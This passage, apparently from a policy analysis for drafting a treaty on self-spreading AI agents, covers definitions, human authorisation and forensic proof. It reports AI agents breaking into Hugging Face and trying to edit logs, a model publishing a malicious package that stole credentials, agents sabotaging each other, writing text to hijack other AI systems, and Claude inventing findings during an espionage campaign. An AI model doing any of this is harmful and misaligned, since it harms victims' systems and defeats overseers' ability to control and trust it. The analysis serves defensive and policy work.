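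The agents also differed from a worm in that their number depended on how many OpenAI was running, not on how many machines they could capture. Many more joined the board after OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. Activity dropped when a large share of the runs ended together around the start of 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish.

The attack clearly fails the consent test because Hugging Face had not agreed to it, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. On the generations test, the account by Wijk and colleagues points to recruitment. The agents gained control of servers at Hugging Face and moved from one to another, but the 700 participants came from OpenAI's exercises and joined when they were already running. The evidence is limited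 because the investigators were missing a small fraction of the activity and relied heavily on AI tools they call "often-unreliable" to read the records.

Drafters might ask whether recruitment should count as self-propagation too. AISI disclosed a second example in August, described in Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026). An agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used the accounts. Some agents in those tests also wrote text intended to make other people's AI systems carry out malicious actions.

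A clause that mentions only *starting* agents could miss that last tactic. An attacker who took over an assistant already running on someone else's computer would gain an agent there without starting one. If that assistant took over others, the attack would spread like the self-copying prompt in case 7. The clause should cover an agent that "starts or takes control of" another. Covering persuasion alone would go too far, because any agents that share a forum influence each other, including the 45 that Anthropic set to work on finding flaws. Under the narrower wording, the Hugging Face attack remains a serious break-in but not self-propagation.

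### A package that ran on 15 systems

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed an incident that looks more like the start of a worm. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the company's Mythos 5 model was given a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model found a document telling the fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

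One of them was a security company's scanner, which automatically installs new packages to check them for malware. The hidden code sent the company's credentials to a collection point, and the model used them to enter more of the company's systems, including a database, according to Anthropic's later and fuller account. In its first explanation, in July, Anthropic accepted that the model believed everything was simulated. It now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence that the internet was real.

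Consent is harder to judge here than in an ordinary break-in, because the security company chose to install unknown software. Consent should cover only the purpose for which the owner ran the program. A government defending a similar attack could argue that the scanner's purpose was to run untrusted packages, but the company had agreed only to inspect the package, which did not include giving it passwords or letting anyone use them. The other 14 systems might need separate answers, since some of their owners may also have installed the package automatically.

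The generations test is easier to apply. All 15 installations came from one package published by one agent, so they belong to a single generation. The original agent later used stolen credentials to enter the security company's database, much as a human intruder might have. Anthropic found that one instance of the model had worked without coordinating with any others. The Shai-Hulud worm of 2025, by contrast, used the credentials it stole to publish more infected packages, which could reach a second set of victims, adding another generation. Most of the harm to the first 15 systems would have been the same with either design.

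### "Self-replicating malware" in a shared system

Two weeks later, Anthropic reported an experiment in which agents attacked each other with what it called "self-replicating malware". The researchers put three instances of the same model on separate virtual machines and told each to rewrite a program on a fourth. Each was to use a different programming language, and none knew about the other two. Over four hours, the agents came to treat each other as saboteurs. Anthropic says agents disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly found and stopped competing programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

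The researchers ran each model 120 times, and outcomes varied widely between models. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended when one agent locked the others out or did not end at all.

A treaty lawyer could easily misread "self-replicating malware" to mean that the agents spread between machines. The agents were fighting over one machine, where a program can replicate indefinitely without spreading, for example by starting a new copy whenever a rival stops the old one. Anthropic's examples are of sabotage on a shared system, not of programs moving to new machines, so they do not establish even a first generation. Consent is also less clear than the word "malware" suggests, because Anthropic had given all three agents access to the fourth machine and so authorised their presence there, though not their sabotage.

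## Lateral movement directed by an operator, and what human authorisation means

An intruder who breaks into a company's network often starts on an unimportant computer, such as a receptionist's laptop, and has to reach the payroll database or the design files from there. Lateral movement means moving from one machine to others within the network. Login details found on one computer often give access to the next. A remote intruder also needs command and control, a channel for directing software on the compromised machines.

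In Case 6, a human intruder uses AI to help with lateral movement, routing each attack through the last machine captured. A clause that excludes this case has to distinguish steps by who directed them. It could forbid only what happens "without human authorisation", but that phrase can mean several things.

### How much the operator decides

In the simplest arrangement, a person takes every step. The intruder looks at the computers within reach, picks one, tries a stolen password and reads the result. Entering ten computers takes at least ten human decisions.

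An agent on the operator's server can take over finding machines, choosing targets and trying to break in. It sends commands through the same channel the operator used, and the compromised machines still only carry out orders. The operator may approve every step, approve a few, or only read a summary afterwards.

In a conventional worm, the code on the captured machine makes these choices itself, as NotPetya did in June 2017. The attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as the Russian military, hid it in an update to an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used to file their taxes. On each computer it reached, NotPetya collected login details and used them to enter others on the same network. It also carried leaked exploits, including the one that WannaCry used. It then made the files on each computer unreadable and displayed a ransom demand, but paying could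 not restore them.

NotPetya moved from machine to machine without an operator directing it. It spread beyond Ukraine through the internal networks of multinational companies, and the Danish shipping group Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. The White House estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

Most of NotPetya's spread was lateral movement, because it took place inside networks the program had already entered. A clause that exempted lateral movement to spare ordinary espionage and security testing would also exempt one of the most destructive worms on record, so any exemption has to depend on what the operator did.

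### The espionage campaign GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation with a central agent and a human supervisor. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsors it. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues cyberattacks, more cautiously calls it a likely China-linked actor.

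The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their framework divided each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and gave them to sub-agents. The operators made some of the decisions and Claude made others.

| Stage | Decided by the operators | Decided by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing organisations | Which ones to attack | Nothing |
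| Breaking in | Whether to go ahead | Which weakness to use, and how |
| Lateral movement | Whether to use stolen logins, and whether to enter especially sensitive systems | Which systems to try, and with which logins |
| Taking data | What to take and keep | Which data looked valuable |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work independently and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. It based this on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which peaked at several operations per second. These shares of the labour are a poor guide to who made the decisions. In one typical break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack, which went ahead only because of that approval.

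Anthropic describes the campaign both as a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention" and as autonomous operation "with human supervision", and both descriptions are defensible. Under a ban on attacks without human authorisation, the operators could point to their approvals at every stage. An accuser could reply that an approval to use stolen logins covered a whole phase, and that Claude alone picked the individual servers.

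On the published evidence, the campaign is still case 6 and not a worm. Claude ran commands on the operators' own testing systems, and Anthropic does not describe any software that installed itself on a victim's machine and spread from there.

### Four things a person might authorise

Drafters have to specify whose authorisation counts. In a penetration test, the owner of the target gives it, whereas in most proposals about AI, the person running the system does. A clause that mentions only "human authorisation" leaves the choice open, so an attacker could satisfy it by approving the attack.

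Even if the clause names the operator, there are four different things that the operator might authorise:

- The launch, when a person starts the agent.
- The class of targets, when a person sets the kind of machine that the agent may enter, such as "computers in this ministry".
- Each target, when a person makes a separate decision to attack each machine.
- Each copy, when a person decides whether the agent may start a new instance on a machine it has entered.

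Requiring a human to authorise the launch excludes almost nothing, because a human normally starts the system. Nicolas Papernot, who led the team behind the Toronto worm, told AFP in an interview carried by The Standard that the agent can replicate once it is running, "but it is launched by a human". Somebody also released WannaCry and NotPetya, and OpenAI's staff started the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

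A stricter clause would require a person to have authorised the spreading itself, not just the agent's launch. This would cover an agent that began to spread unprompted while working on another task. But it would permit deliberate attacks, because anyone who releases a worm on purpose has authorised it to spread.

How much authorising a class of targets restrains an agent depends on how wide the class is. "The 40 servers in this building" limits an agent tightly, while "all computers running Windows" hardly limits it at all. The attackers behind NotPetya could say that they had chosen Ukrainian firms by choosing the accounting program through which they released it, although the worm also reached companies far from Ukraine.

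Authorising each target is different from authorising each copy. The Toronto worm captured some machines without managing to start a copy on them. A state could approve every break-in and leave the copying to the software, or approve only the copying.

| Did a person authorise | NotPetya | Toronto worm | GTG-1002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the launch? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| the class of targets? | Loosely, by choosing which software update to infect | Yes, the test network | Yes, the organisations |
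| each target? | No | No | Each organisation, but not each machine |
| each copy? | No | No | Anthropic describes none |

### What existing red lines require of people

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on a list of red lines that no AI system should cross. Under the IDAIS-Beijing statement, no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities.

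Requiring human assistance makes this stricter than a rule that requires only approval. The Toronto worm copied itself without human help, so it would cross the line even if a person had approved every copy. A government could argue, though, that pressing the button that lets a copy start counts as assistance.

The wording has other gaps for a treaty on cyber agents. It covers what a system is "able to" do, so it brings back Cohen's problem of judging a program by its capability. It does not specify whose approval counts. It refers to new systems with similar or greater abilities, so it probably misses the design in Anthropic's October 2026 experiment, in which a large model installed a much smaller one. The statement also has a separate line against AI systems that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks causing serious financial loss or equivalent harm. Whether a campaign like GTG-1002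 crosses that line again depends on what "autonomously" means, which is uncertain.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, is less useful to a drafter. It urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, and mentions human control only in a warning that "meaningful human control" will become harder to exert. Its text does not mention copying, cyberattacks or authorisation. The organisers' separate list of examples does include AI systems that can replicate without explicit human authorisation, which resembles the Beijing rule without its requirement for human assistance.

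Governments have negotiated in more detail over lethal autonomous weapons systems, which find and attack targets without a person carrying out those steps. These talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties include the United States, China and Russia. After three years of work, an expert group under the convention agreed on a report on 5 September 2026. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the report among the meeting's documents. The text is not binding, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, and agreement by consensus means only that no state objected.

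The text requires human judgement, but it does not require a person to approve each target. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the text affirms the need for human control and judgement to comply with international law. OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, by a South Korean campaigner who attended, quotes the central sentence, which begins "Regardless of how control is exercised, human beings need to exercise judgement". People have to use that judgement to decide which measures the law of armed conflict requires, and then put them into practice. The campaigner's examples are limiting the area and time in which a drone operates and making sure that it can stop if civilians appear.

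The delegates argued over whether "control" or "human judgement" should come first. Earlier drafts required "human judgement and control", and the final one has "control and human judgement". Egypt's delegate objected that, with control first, a state might claim to comply merely by fitting a safety device to a machine. China and other countries wanted judgement first, while the United States led those that wanted control first. OhmyNews reports that Ireland and Norway pressed for days to add the sentence about human judgement.

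Several governments think the text demands little supervision. Hours before its adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that it does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. Türkiye also understood the text to permit autonomous functions within limits that a person had authorised beforehand. A week later, Russia said that states should choose the forms of control for themselves, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparatory meeting.

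An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), helps to explain what "control" might involve. It would have had states limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks that a system may make autonomously, prevent the system from significantly changing its own mission, and make sure that they could deactivate it. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep the detailed measures on human control in a later version. Human Rights Watch found that the final text no longer referred to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

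A limit on the number of autonomous attacks makes sense only if one authorisation can cover several. Someone could build a worm that infects at most 500 military computers in one country, stops after two days and deletes itself. It would comply with limits on targets, time, area and number but still spread by itself. Rules borrowed from autonomous weapons would therefore restrict how states use such a worm but not ban it.

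In the negotiation, the chair recorded the group's understanding that a "specific group of targets" means a group chosen by the people planning the attack, such as a particular military formation. If people set only a category and the system chooses which objects in it to attack, the system counts as autonomous. Applied to worms, this would mean that authorising a class of machines is not enough to make the spread human-directed.

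The chair's distinction is still hard to apply to a computer network. The operators of GTG-1002 named particular companies, which looks like choosing a formation. Claude then decided which of a company's servers to enter, which looks like choosing within a class. The ICRC, Pakistan, Brazil and others had wanted the phrase "group of specific targets", partly because they feared that a data profile, such as people in certain clothing, might pass as a specific group. They did not get that wording, and a government defending a worm could argue that "this ministry's network" was a specific group.

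The talks also showed that states are reluctant to restrict possession. Under the December draft, states were not to manufacture or stockpile autonomous weapons that could not comply with the law of armed conflict. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explains that he removed the paragraph because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. In November, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, the convention's parties failed to agree on opening treaty negotiations and decided to keep working on possible rules until 2028. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

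### Approving every target at two different speeds

A treaty could go further and allow spread only if a person approved each machine. Whether anyone could comply would depend on how fast the worm spread. At 1,000 machines an hour, a single approver would have 3.6 seconds for each. The operators of GTG-1002 needed two to ten minutes to review one break-in. At that pace, reviewing 1,000 machines an hour would keep between 34 and 167 people busy at once, before allowing for shifts.

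| Worm | Time between machines | Approvers needed at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red I, about 30,000 machines an hour | 0.12 seconds | 5,000 |
| A worm taking 1,000 machines an hour | 3.6 seconds | 167 |
| A worm taking 100 machines an hour | 36 seconds | 17 |
| Toronto worm, 20.4 copies in seven days | 8.2 hours | 1, busy for about 2% of the time |

At the higher speeds, the operator has to slow the worm down or turn approval into a formality. An approver with 3.6 seconds per decision has time to click but not to assess the target, and one who accepts a list of 1,000 machines at once has authorised a group rather than each machine. A right to object is weaker still, because the worm continues unless someone objects in time.

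The Toronto worm spread slowly enough for an operator to approve every copy. Making 20.4 copies in seven days would require one approval about every eight hours. If the operator also had to approve the failed attempts to take over a machine, there would be roughly 50 approvals in the week, or about one every three hours. At ten minutes each, the 20.4 approvals would take about three and a half hours in total.

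Waiting for approval would hardly slow the worm either. Its chains averaged 5.1 generations, so a ten-minute wait at each one would add less than an hour to a week-long run. With three people taking turns, a state could have a human approve every step and the worm would spread just as far. A single approver who went home at night would slow it more, because requests would wait until morning.

If *a* people are on duty at all times and each decision takes *m* minutes, they can approve at most 60*a*/*m* machines an hour. At ten minutes a decision, one desk staffed day and night can approve up to 144 machines a day, or about 1,000 a week. A hundred desks could approve about 100,000 a week, which is expensive but possible for a large military.

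A rule based on approval therefore limits how fast an attack spreads, because the number of compromised machines can grow only as fast as people approve, but it does not limit how far a patient attacker can go. It would most restrain conventional worms like Code Red I, which contain no AI. It would least restrain slow worms that use a model to work out a way into each machine, and those are the main reason for a treaty about AI agents. This may change if AI worms become much faster, as Palisade Research's simulation suggests they could, but a clause should not depend on their speed.

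The rule would also classify the same program differently depending on one setting. An operator could run a worm with approval switched on, comply with the treaty, and then switch approval off during a crisis without changing anything else about the worm.

### Why accountable approval still matters

Supporters of keeping approval in the treaty can reply that it was meant to make people accountable as well as to slow attacks. A person who has approved an attack on a hospital's computer can be asked why, and cannot easily blame a malfunction. The December 2025 draft on autonomous weapons rested on the same idea, that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Approval also gives people a way to stop the worm, since it cannot keep spreading if they stop approving.

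These are good reasons, but they assume that the approver knows what they are approving. The Lieber Institute's *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (2026) reports that military-law specialists at a workshop doubted this would hold in AI-enabled cyber operations. They warned that the speed and scale of attacks could overwhelm operators, and of automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output out of habit. Some thought that a commander under time pressure might reasonably rely on such output without checking it, which would make the approver hard to blame.

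GTG-1002 shows that the problem exists even when there is time to check. Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have logins that did not work. An approver who knows a target only through the agent's report may believe that a server belongs to an arms factory when it belongs to a clinic. A slow worm gives its operator time to check, but a ban would not make the operator check.

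Approval should remain a duty on states that conduct cyber operations, with a named officer answerable for each operation, but it should not determine whether the spread is forbidden. The ban could apply whether or not somebody approved each step, exempting only steps that a person directed. For a step to qualify, a person would have to choose the particular machine and give the command to attack it. Approving a target that the software had found and was ready to enter would not be enough.

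This exemption would cover a human intruder who works through the most recently captured machine. It would not cover the Toronto worm, even with a human approver, or an agent like the one in GTG-1002 if that agent began attacking from machines it had captured. Governments whose intelligence services want to work that way may refuse to sign. Some might try to meet the test on paper by having officers "choose" from a list with one name on it, and only the attacker would hold the record of who chose what.

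## What can be proved after an attack

Only the attacker has a record of who chose each target, and a state accused of releasing a worm is unlikely to hand it over. Investigators therefore have to work from the traces the attack left on other people's computers and networks. They also have to persuade governments that distrust the accuser, so it matters who collected the evidence and whether others can check it.

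### Who holds the evidence

| Evidence | Who holds it | How long it lasts | Would a rival state believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured samples of the program | Victims and security companies | Indefinitely, once somebody saves a copy | Fairly likely, because its own analysts can take the program apart |
| Logs on victims' machines | The victims | Often only days or months, and less if the attacker deletes them | Only with support from other evidence |
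| Network traffic | Internet companies, researchers and intelligence agencies | Moments, unless somebody records it | More likely if networks in several countries recorded the same thing |
| Records of queries to a hosted model | The model provider | As long as company policy or the law requires | Unlikely if the provider comes from the accuser's country |
| The attacker's own systems | The attacker | As long as the attacker likes | Probably, if investigators obtained it openly, which is rare |

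A worm has to leave something on each machine it captures, so investigators can usually get a sample, and analysts in Beijing and Washington can examine the same file. A sample of an AI agent may reveal less than one of WannaCry, because the model that made the decisions may have been running on another machine. But an agent may also leave notes. The Toronto worm had a memory that kept its discoveries between queries to the model. Notes like these could show which targets an agent considered and why it chose one. However, Guan and colleagues chose not to make the Toronto worm cover its tracks, and a military worm might delete its notes after every step.

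Logs are easier to dispute. A victim could edit them before showing them to anyone, and an attacker could edit them too, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to do. Logs are harder to falsify if a company immediately copies them to a separate computer. In the workshop account that the Lieber Institute published, participants observed that AI makes cyber operations harder for victim states to detect. If a victim notices an attack late, its systems may have already overwritten the relevant logs.

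Network traffic can reveal a great deal even without access to any victim. Witty, a worm released in March 2004, infected more than 12,000 computers in 75 minutes. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, studied it through two network telescopes, which record traffic sent to large blocks of unused internet addresses. Each telescope covered one in every 256 addresses. The reconstruction worked as follows:

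1. Witty chose addresses with a formula whose output looked random but followed a fixed sequence. The researchers had a copy of the worm, so they knew the formula.
2. From the packets that reached a telescope, they worked out where in the sequence an infected machine was.
3. They could then list the other packets that this machine had sent, including those that the telescope never saw.
4. When a new victim appeared, they checked which infected machine had sent it a copy of the worm in the previous ten seconds.

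They estimated about a 1% chance that two machines had done so, so the sender they found was very probably the source. They had not yet built a complete propagation tree when they published. The method also depended on Witty's simple formula and on the worm trying addresses across the whole internet. An agent that picked its next victim from files on the last one would probably send nothing to a telescope.

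Apart from what the attacker holds, the AI provider's records are the best evidence of whether a person or a model made a decision. The public knows who decided what in the GTG-1002 campaign because Anthropic could read the operators' exchanges with Claude. China has little reason to accept an American company's summary of such records, and the United States would probably distrust one from Alibaba. Providers could let outside analysts read the queries themselves, but these may contain data stolen from the victims. A worm that runs an open-weight model on captured machines has no provider, so any records of its queries are on machines the attacker can wipe.

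Investigators sometimes obtain part of the attacker's own system. A 2020 variant of PlugX, a program for controlling computers remotely, copies itself to USB sticks. In September 2023 two researchers at the French security company Sekoia took over an abandoned internet address from which the worm's operators had sent commands, at a cost of $7 (Aimé and Meslay, 2024, *Unplugging PlugX*). Infected computers were still contacting it. Sekoia had expected a few thousand victims, The Record reports, but saw between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses a day and more than 2.5 million over six months. Control of the address gave the researchers a rough count of infections but no record of earlier commands, and they still did not know whether the worm had started from one computer or several.

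### Stuxnet's record of its own path

Stuxnet is the best precedent for proving that a worm spread through several generations. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and it was built to sabotage industrial equipment, most likely Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. According to the February 2011 edition of Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, each time the worm infected a computer, it added an entry to a record inside itself with the time and the computer's name, network domain (a group of computers under common management) and Windows version. Later variants also recorded internet addresses. A sample from the twentieth computer in a chain therefore contained entries for the nineteen before it.

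Symantec, an American security company, gathered 3,280 different samples, which together recorded about 12,000 infections. It traced all of these infections to ten initial ones at five organisations, each with a presence in Iran. The samples contained the names of 1,800 domains, so the worm had spread well beyond the organisations where it started.

This took months and required samples from six other companies, including Microsoft and the Russian firm Kaspersky. According to Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available*, the records had been "largely useless" the previous September because the company had too few samples. Even with the added samples, the reconstruction was partial. Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers by late September 2010, roughly eight times as many as it could place in the tree. Most branches were single lines, in which each computer infected only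 one other. The worm limited its own spread, but Symantec thought missing samples were the larger reason for this pattern. It also warned that the times could be wrong, because they came from the clocks of the infected computers.

Kaspersky separately analysed more than 2,000 Stuxnet files. Its *Stuxnet* (2014) identified the organisations that Symantec had left unnamed, though Kaspersky was unsure which of two Iranian companies was the fifth organisation. It also traced one branch of the infection, in which the worm passed on 24 April 2010 from Behpajooh, an engineering company in Isfahan, to a network that most likely belonged to Iran's largest steelmaker. By July that branch had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

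A Russian and an American company thus read the same kind of record and largely agreed, which is about the best confirmation one could expect under a treaty. The check was not fully independent, because Kaspersky had supplied samples to Symantec and knew Symantec's results. Symantec dates the first infection at the fourth organisation to 19 July 2009, while Kaspersky dates it to 7 July. This difference does not affect their shared finding that the organisation was one of the first five targets.

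To forge the entries in Stuxnet's record of its infections, somebody would have had to insert consistent histories into thousands of files that several competing companies had collected separately, though a sceptical government might still allege forgery. But Stuxnet's developers chose to build that record into the worm, and the developers of the next worm can leave it out. Investigators would then have to trace the spread from one machine to another using logs and traffic, which can mislead them.

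### Relayed commands leave the same trail

Suppose an operator captures machine A, uses it to break into B, and then uses B to break into C. The logs on C show an attack from B, and the logs on B show an attack from A, just as they would if a worm had spread from A to B to C. A propagation tree records where each attack came from, but not whether software on the source machine or a distant person decided to make it. An investigator who relies on the tree alone could mistake case 6, the operator's central server, for a worm.

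Intruders routinely relay traffic through compromised machines. MITRE ATT&CK's *Proxy* describes how they pass commands between compromised machines inside a network, which reduces the number of outside connections and hides where the traffic is really going. An advisory from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) describes a larger example, in which Russia's security service, the FSB, used many computers infected with its Snake espionage program to relay disguised traffic to and from its real targets. Relaying traffic does not by itself make a computer a source of further infections.

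A worm acting on its own can also be mistaken for a relayed attack. Nobody was directing the Toronto worm, but its copies sent their queries back through their parent copies, and the model's answers returned by the same route. Somebody watching the network would have seen reports travelling towards one machine and commands coming back, much as in a relayed attack.

To tell the two apart, investigators can look for decision logic on the captured machines, meaning code or instructions that find the next target and start a new copy there. Stuxnet contained everything it needed because its target computers were unlikely to have an internet connection. This kind of evidence settled a question about the Witty worm. At one American military site, 110 machines began spreading Witty within ten seconds of its release, much too quickly for the worm to have found them by chance. Earlier researchers thought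 the attacker might already have controlled these machines. Kumar and colleagues found that the machines' traffic matched the full Witty program, including the part that overwrites sections of the disk. They concluded that the machines were running ordinary copies, and that the worm had reached them first because its creator had given it a list of targets. The machine that released Witty behaved differently and was running a separate program.

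Decision logic is harder to identify in an AI agent, because the same harness can wait for an operator's instructions or pursue a goal by itself. Investigators would need the prompt as well as the harness, and preferably the agent's notes. A command channel does not rule out self-propagation. According to Aimé and Meslay, PlugX waited for commands on each infected computer and also infected any USB stick that somebody plugged in. Investigators must also link any spreading function they find to actual infections, because the function may not work. The one in PROMPTFLUX was apparently unfinished.

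Spread that continues after defenders cut the command traffic is strong evidence of a worm, since an operator who cannot reach the captured machines is not choosing their targets. Such spread is hard to measure, though. Symantec counted Stuxnet infections by watching computers contact the worm's command servers. On 22 August 2010 its count of new infections from Iran fell to zero, most likely because Iran had blocked the connections. The worm may have kept spreading there, but Symantec could no longer see it.

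PlugX does not clearly provide the missing example. SecurityWeek's *Self-Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* reports that the network of infected machines remained active although its operators had lost control of it. But the daily requests from those machines could all have come from computers infected before then. To prove continued spread, investigators would need infections dated after the operators lost control. They would also have to rule out another command channel, and Aimé and Meslay could not establish the status of three other addresses that PlugX had used.

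If the spread stops when defenders cut the connection, investigators learn much less, because malware that queries a hosted model would stop just as an operator's tools would. The evidence that could distinguish the two is then in the model provider's records or on the attacker's server. Speed can sometimes help, since nobody could have chosen 110 machines one by one in ten seconds. But a person could easily have chosen the Toronto worm's targets at the pace it spread.

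A state accused of releasing a worm could exploit this uncertainty by claiming that an officer had directed every step, but it would then have to admit to the intrusion. Most governments deny such operations, so the claim may appeal more to the accused state's allies, who can say that the evidence is consistent with a human operator. A treaty could therefore treat human direction as a defence for the accused to prove. Otherwise the accuser would have to show that no person was involved, using records it will almost never have.

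### How many links survive

The more generations a treaty requires, the more links an accuser has to document. Suppose, for illustration, that each link between two machines has a 70% chance of surviving in the logs, independently of the others. Showing a second generation takes two links, one from the operator to the first victim and one from that victim to another. Investigators could document both links 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). They could document every link in a five-link chain, about as long as those in the Toronto experiment, only 17% of the time (0.7<sup>5</sup>).

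A successful worm leaves many short chains, and an accuser may need only one. If ten two-link chains share no links and each has a 49% chance of surviving complete, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.49)<sup>10</sup>, or 99.9%. It is therefore much easier to prove that a worm met a low generation threshold, and a low threshold is also harder to exploit.

The 99.9% figure depends heavily on the assumption that links survive independently. If all ten chains pass through the same first victim, they share a link, and the chance of documenting at least one chain falls to about 70%. Log deletion has a similar effect, because an attacker who can erase the logs on one machine can often erase them on all. The table keeps the average chance for each link at 70% but varies how the losses occur. In the middle column, one attack in five loses every log, and in the other four, each link has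 an 87.5% chance of surviving.

| What investigators can document | Links survive independently | One attack in five loses every log | Either all logs survive or none do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particular two-link chain | 49% | 61% | 70% |
| A particular five-link chain | 17% | 41% | 70% |
| At least one of ten two-link chains | 99.9% | 80% | 70% |
| At least one of ten five-link chains | 84% | 80% | 70% |

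When logs disappear together, extra chains add little evidence, and the advantage of a low threshold shrinks. Proof then depends on evidence the attacker could not reach, such as recorded traffic, samples a security company had already collected, or logs on a separate system. A record like the one Stuxnet kept in each copy of itself would help even more, because one sample from the end of a chain would document every earlier link.

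Requiring a minimum number of second-generation machines, to protect against accidents, also makes proof harder. Suppose a clause requires ten such machines and a worm captured twenty, each through a separate chain. If records are lost independently, investigators could document ten or more complete chains only about 55% of the time. If the worm had captured forty, they could do so more than 99% of the time. The minimum would therefore protect small outbreaks more than its drafters intended, while making little difference to large ones.

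### Which parts of a definition outsiders could establish

The table ranks the possible parts of a definition from the easiest to the hardest for outsiders to establish.

| Part of the definition | Best evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Copying | Samples from several machines | Copies may differ, or the attacker may wipe them |
| 2. Lack of consent | The owner's statement and signs of a break-in | The owner may be an interested party |
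| 3. Generations | Logs, recorded traffic, and any record in the samples | Missing links, and relayed attacks that look the same |
| 4. Place of inference | A model file on the captured machine, or the address that the program queried | The address may lead only to another relay |
| 5. Human authorisation | Decision logic, the timing of attacks, provider records | The attacker holds the decisive records |
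| 6. Intent | The attacker's orders and messages | Outsiders hardly ever see them |

Copying is the easiest element to prove because several laboratories can examine the same files. Lack of consent is nearly as easy to prove in an ordinary break-in, since owners rarely leave a flaw open in order to let strangers in. It is harder to prove if the accused produces a contract for a penetration test or a record that a user clicked "agree", but a panel can read those documents.

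Inference is easiest to locate when it happened on a captured machine. If investigators find a model file there, along with software that was running it, the worm was probably using that machine for inference. If they find no model, they may learn only the address to which the program sent its queries. PROMPTSTEAL's queries led to a known service at Hugging Face. Queries to a state's private server would not, and outsiders might struggle to prove that a language model had written the answers. The text of the queries would often show this, because ordinary servers don't need prompts. Any treaty limited to AI agents will depend on this kind of evidence, whereas a ban on all hostile self-propagation would not need it.

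Intent is the hardest thing to prove, even when analysts have the entire program. Stuxnet searched for a particular industrial set-up, which reveals much about its purpose. But Symantec could only judge that the infections elsewhere were probably unintended, and Kaspersky attributed them to errors or design flaws. Stuxnet also contained a second sabotage routine that its developers had disabled, and Symantec could not be certain what it was for.

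The same difficulty affects the incident channel between the United States and China. In an interview with VOA, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution divided possible incidents into accidents during research and deliberate attacks. That division helps governments decide how to respond, but it depends on intent, so the first message about a spreading agent will often have to leave open whether the spread was accidental or deliberate.

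### Who judges, and who sent it

A government that accuses another of releasing a worm has to prove what the software did and who sent it. Analysts in several countries can often establish what it did by examining the same samples. Identifying the sender, known as attribution, relies more on intelligence that governments do not want to publish, and clues in the software itself are easy to plant.

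Stuxnet contained several clues that could mislead investigators. It would not infect a computer that carried the number 19790509, which could stand for 9 May 1979, the day a firing squad in Tehran executed Habib Elghanian, the first Jew put to death by Iran's new Islamic government. This might suggest Israeli involvement, but Symantec warned against that conclusion because attackers "would have the natural desire to implicate another party". The number might also mean nothing. Parts of the worm carried valid digital signatures from two hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, because the attackers had obtained the companies' signing certificates.

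Tracing a worm back to the first machine also has limits. Kumar and colleagues traced Witty's release to an internet address at a European provider, but an address does not identify the person using it, and an attacker can release a worm through a chain of other people's computers. Researchers link the PlugX worm to Mustang Panda, a hacking group with ties to China, but anyone who took over the worm's abandoned address, as Sekoia did, could have sent commands to the infected machines. If those machines attacked a hospital, proving who wrote PlugX would not prove who ordered the attack.

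Separating the two questions would make it easier to find judges. Security companies from different countries could examine the software, as they did with Stuxnet, although governments may suspect them of favoring their own countries. Public authorities can also act on a private finding. Security Affairs reports that French authorities used Sekoia's work in an operation to remove PlugX from thousands of machines in France. It also reports that partner countries received the removal tool through Europol, the EU's police agency.

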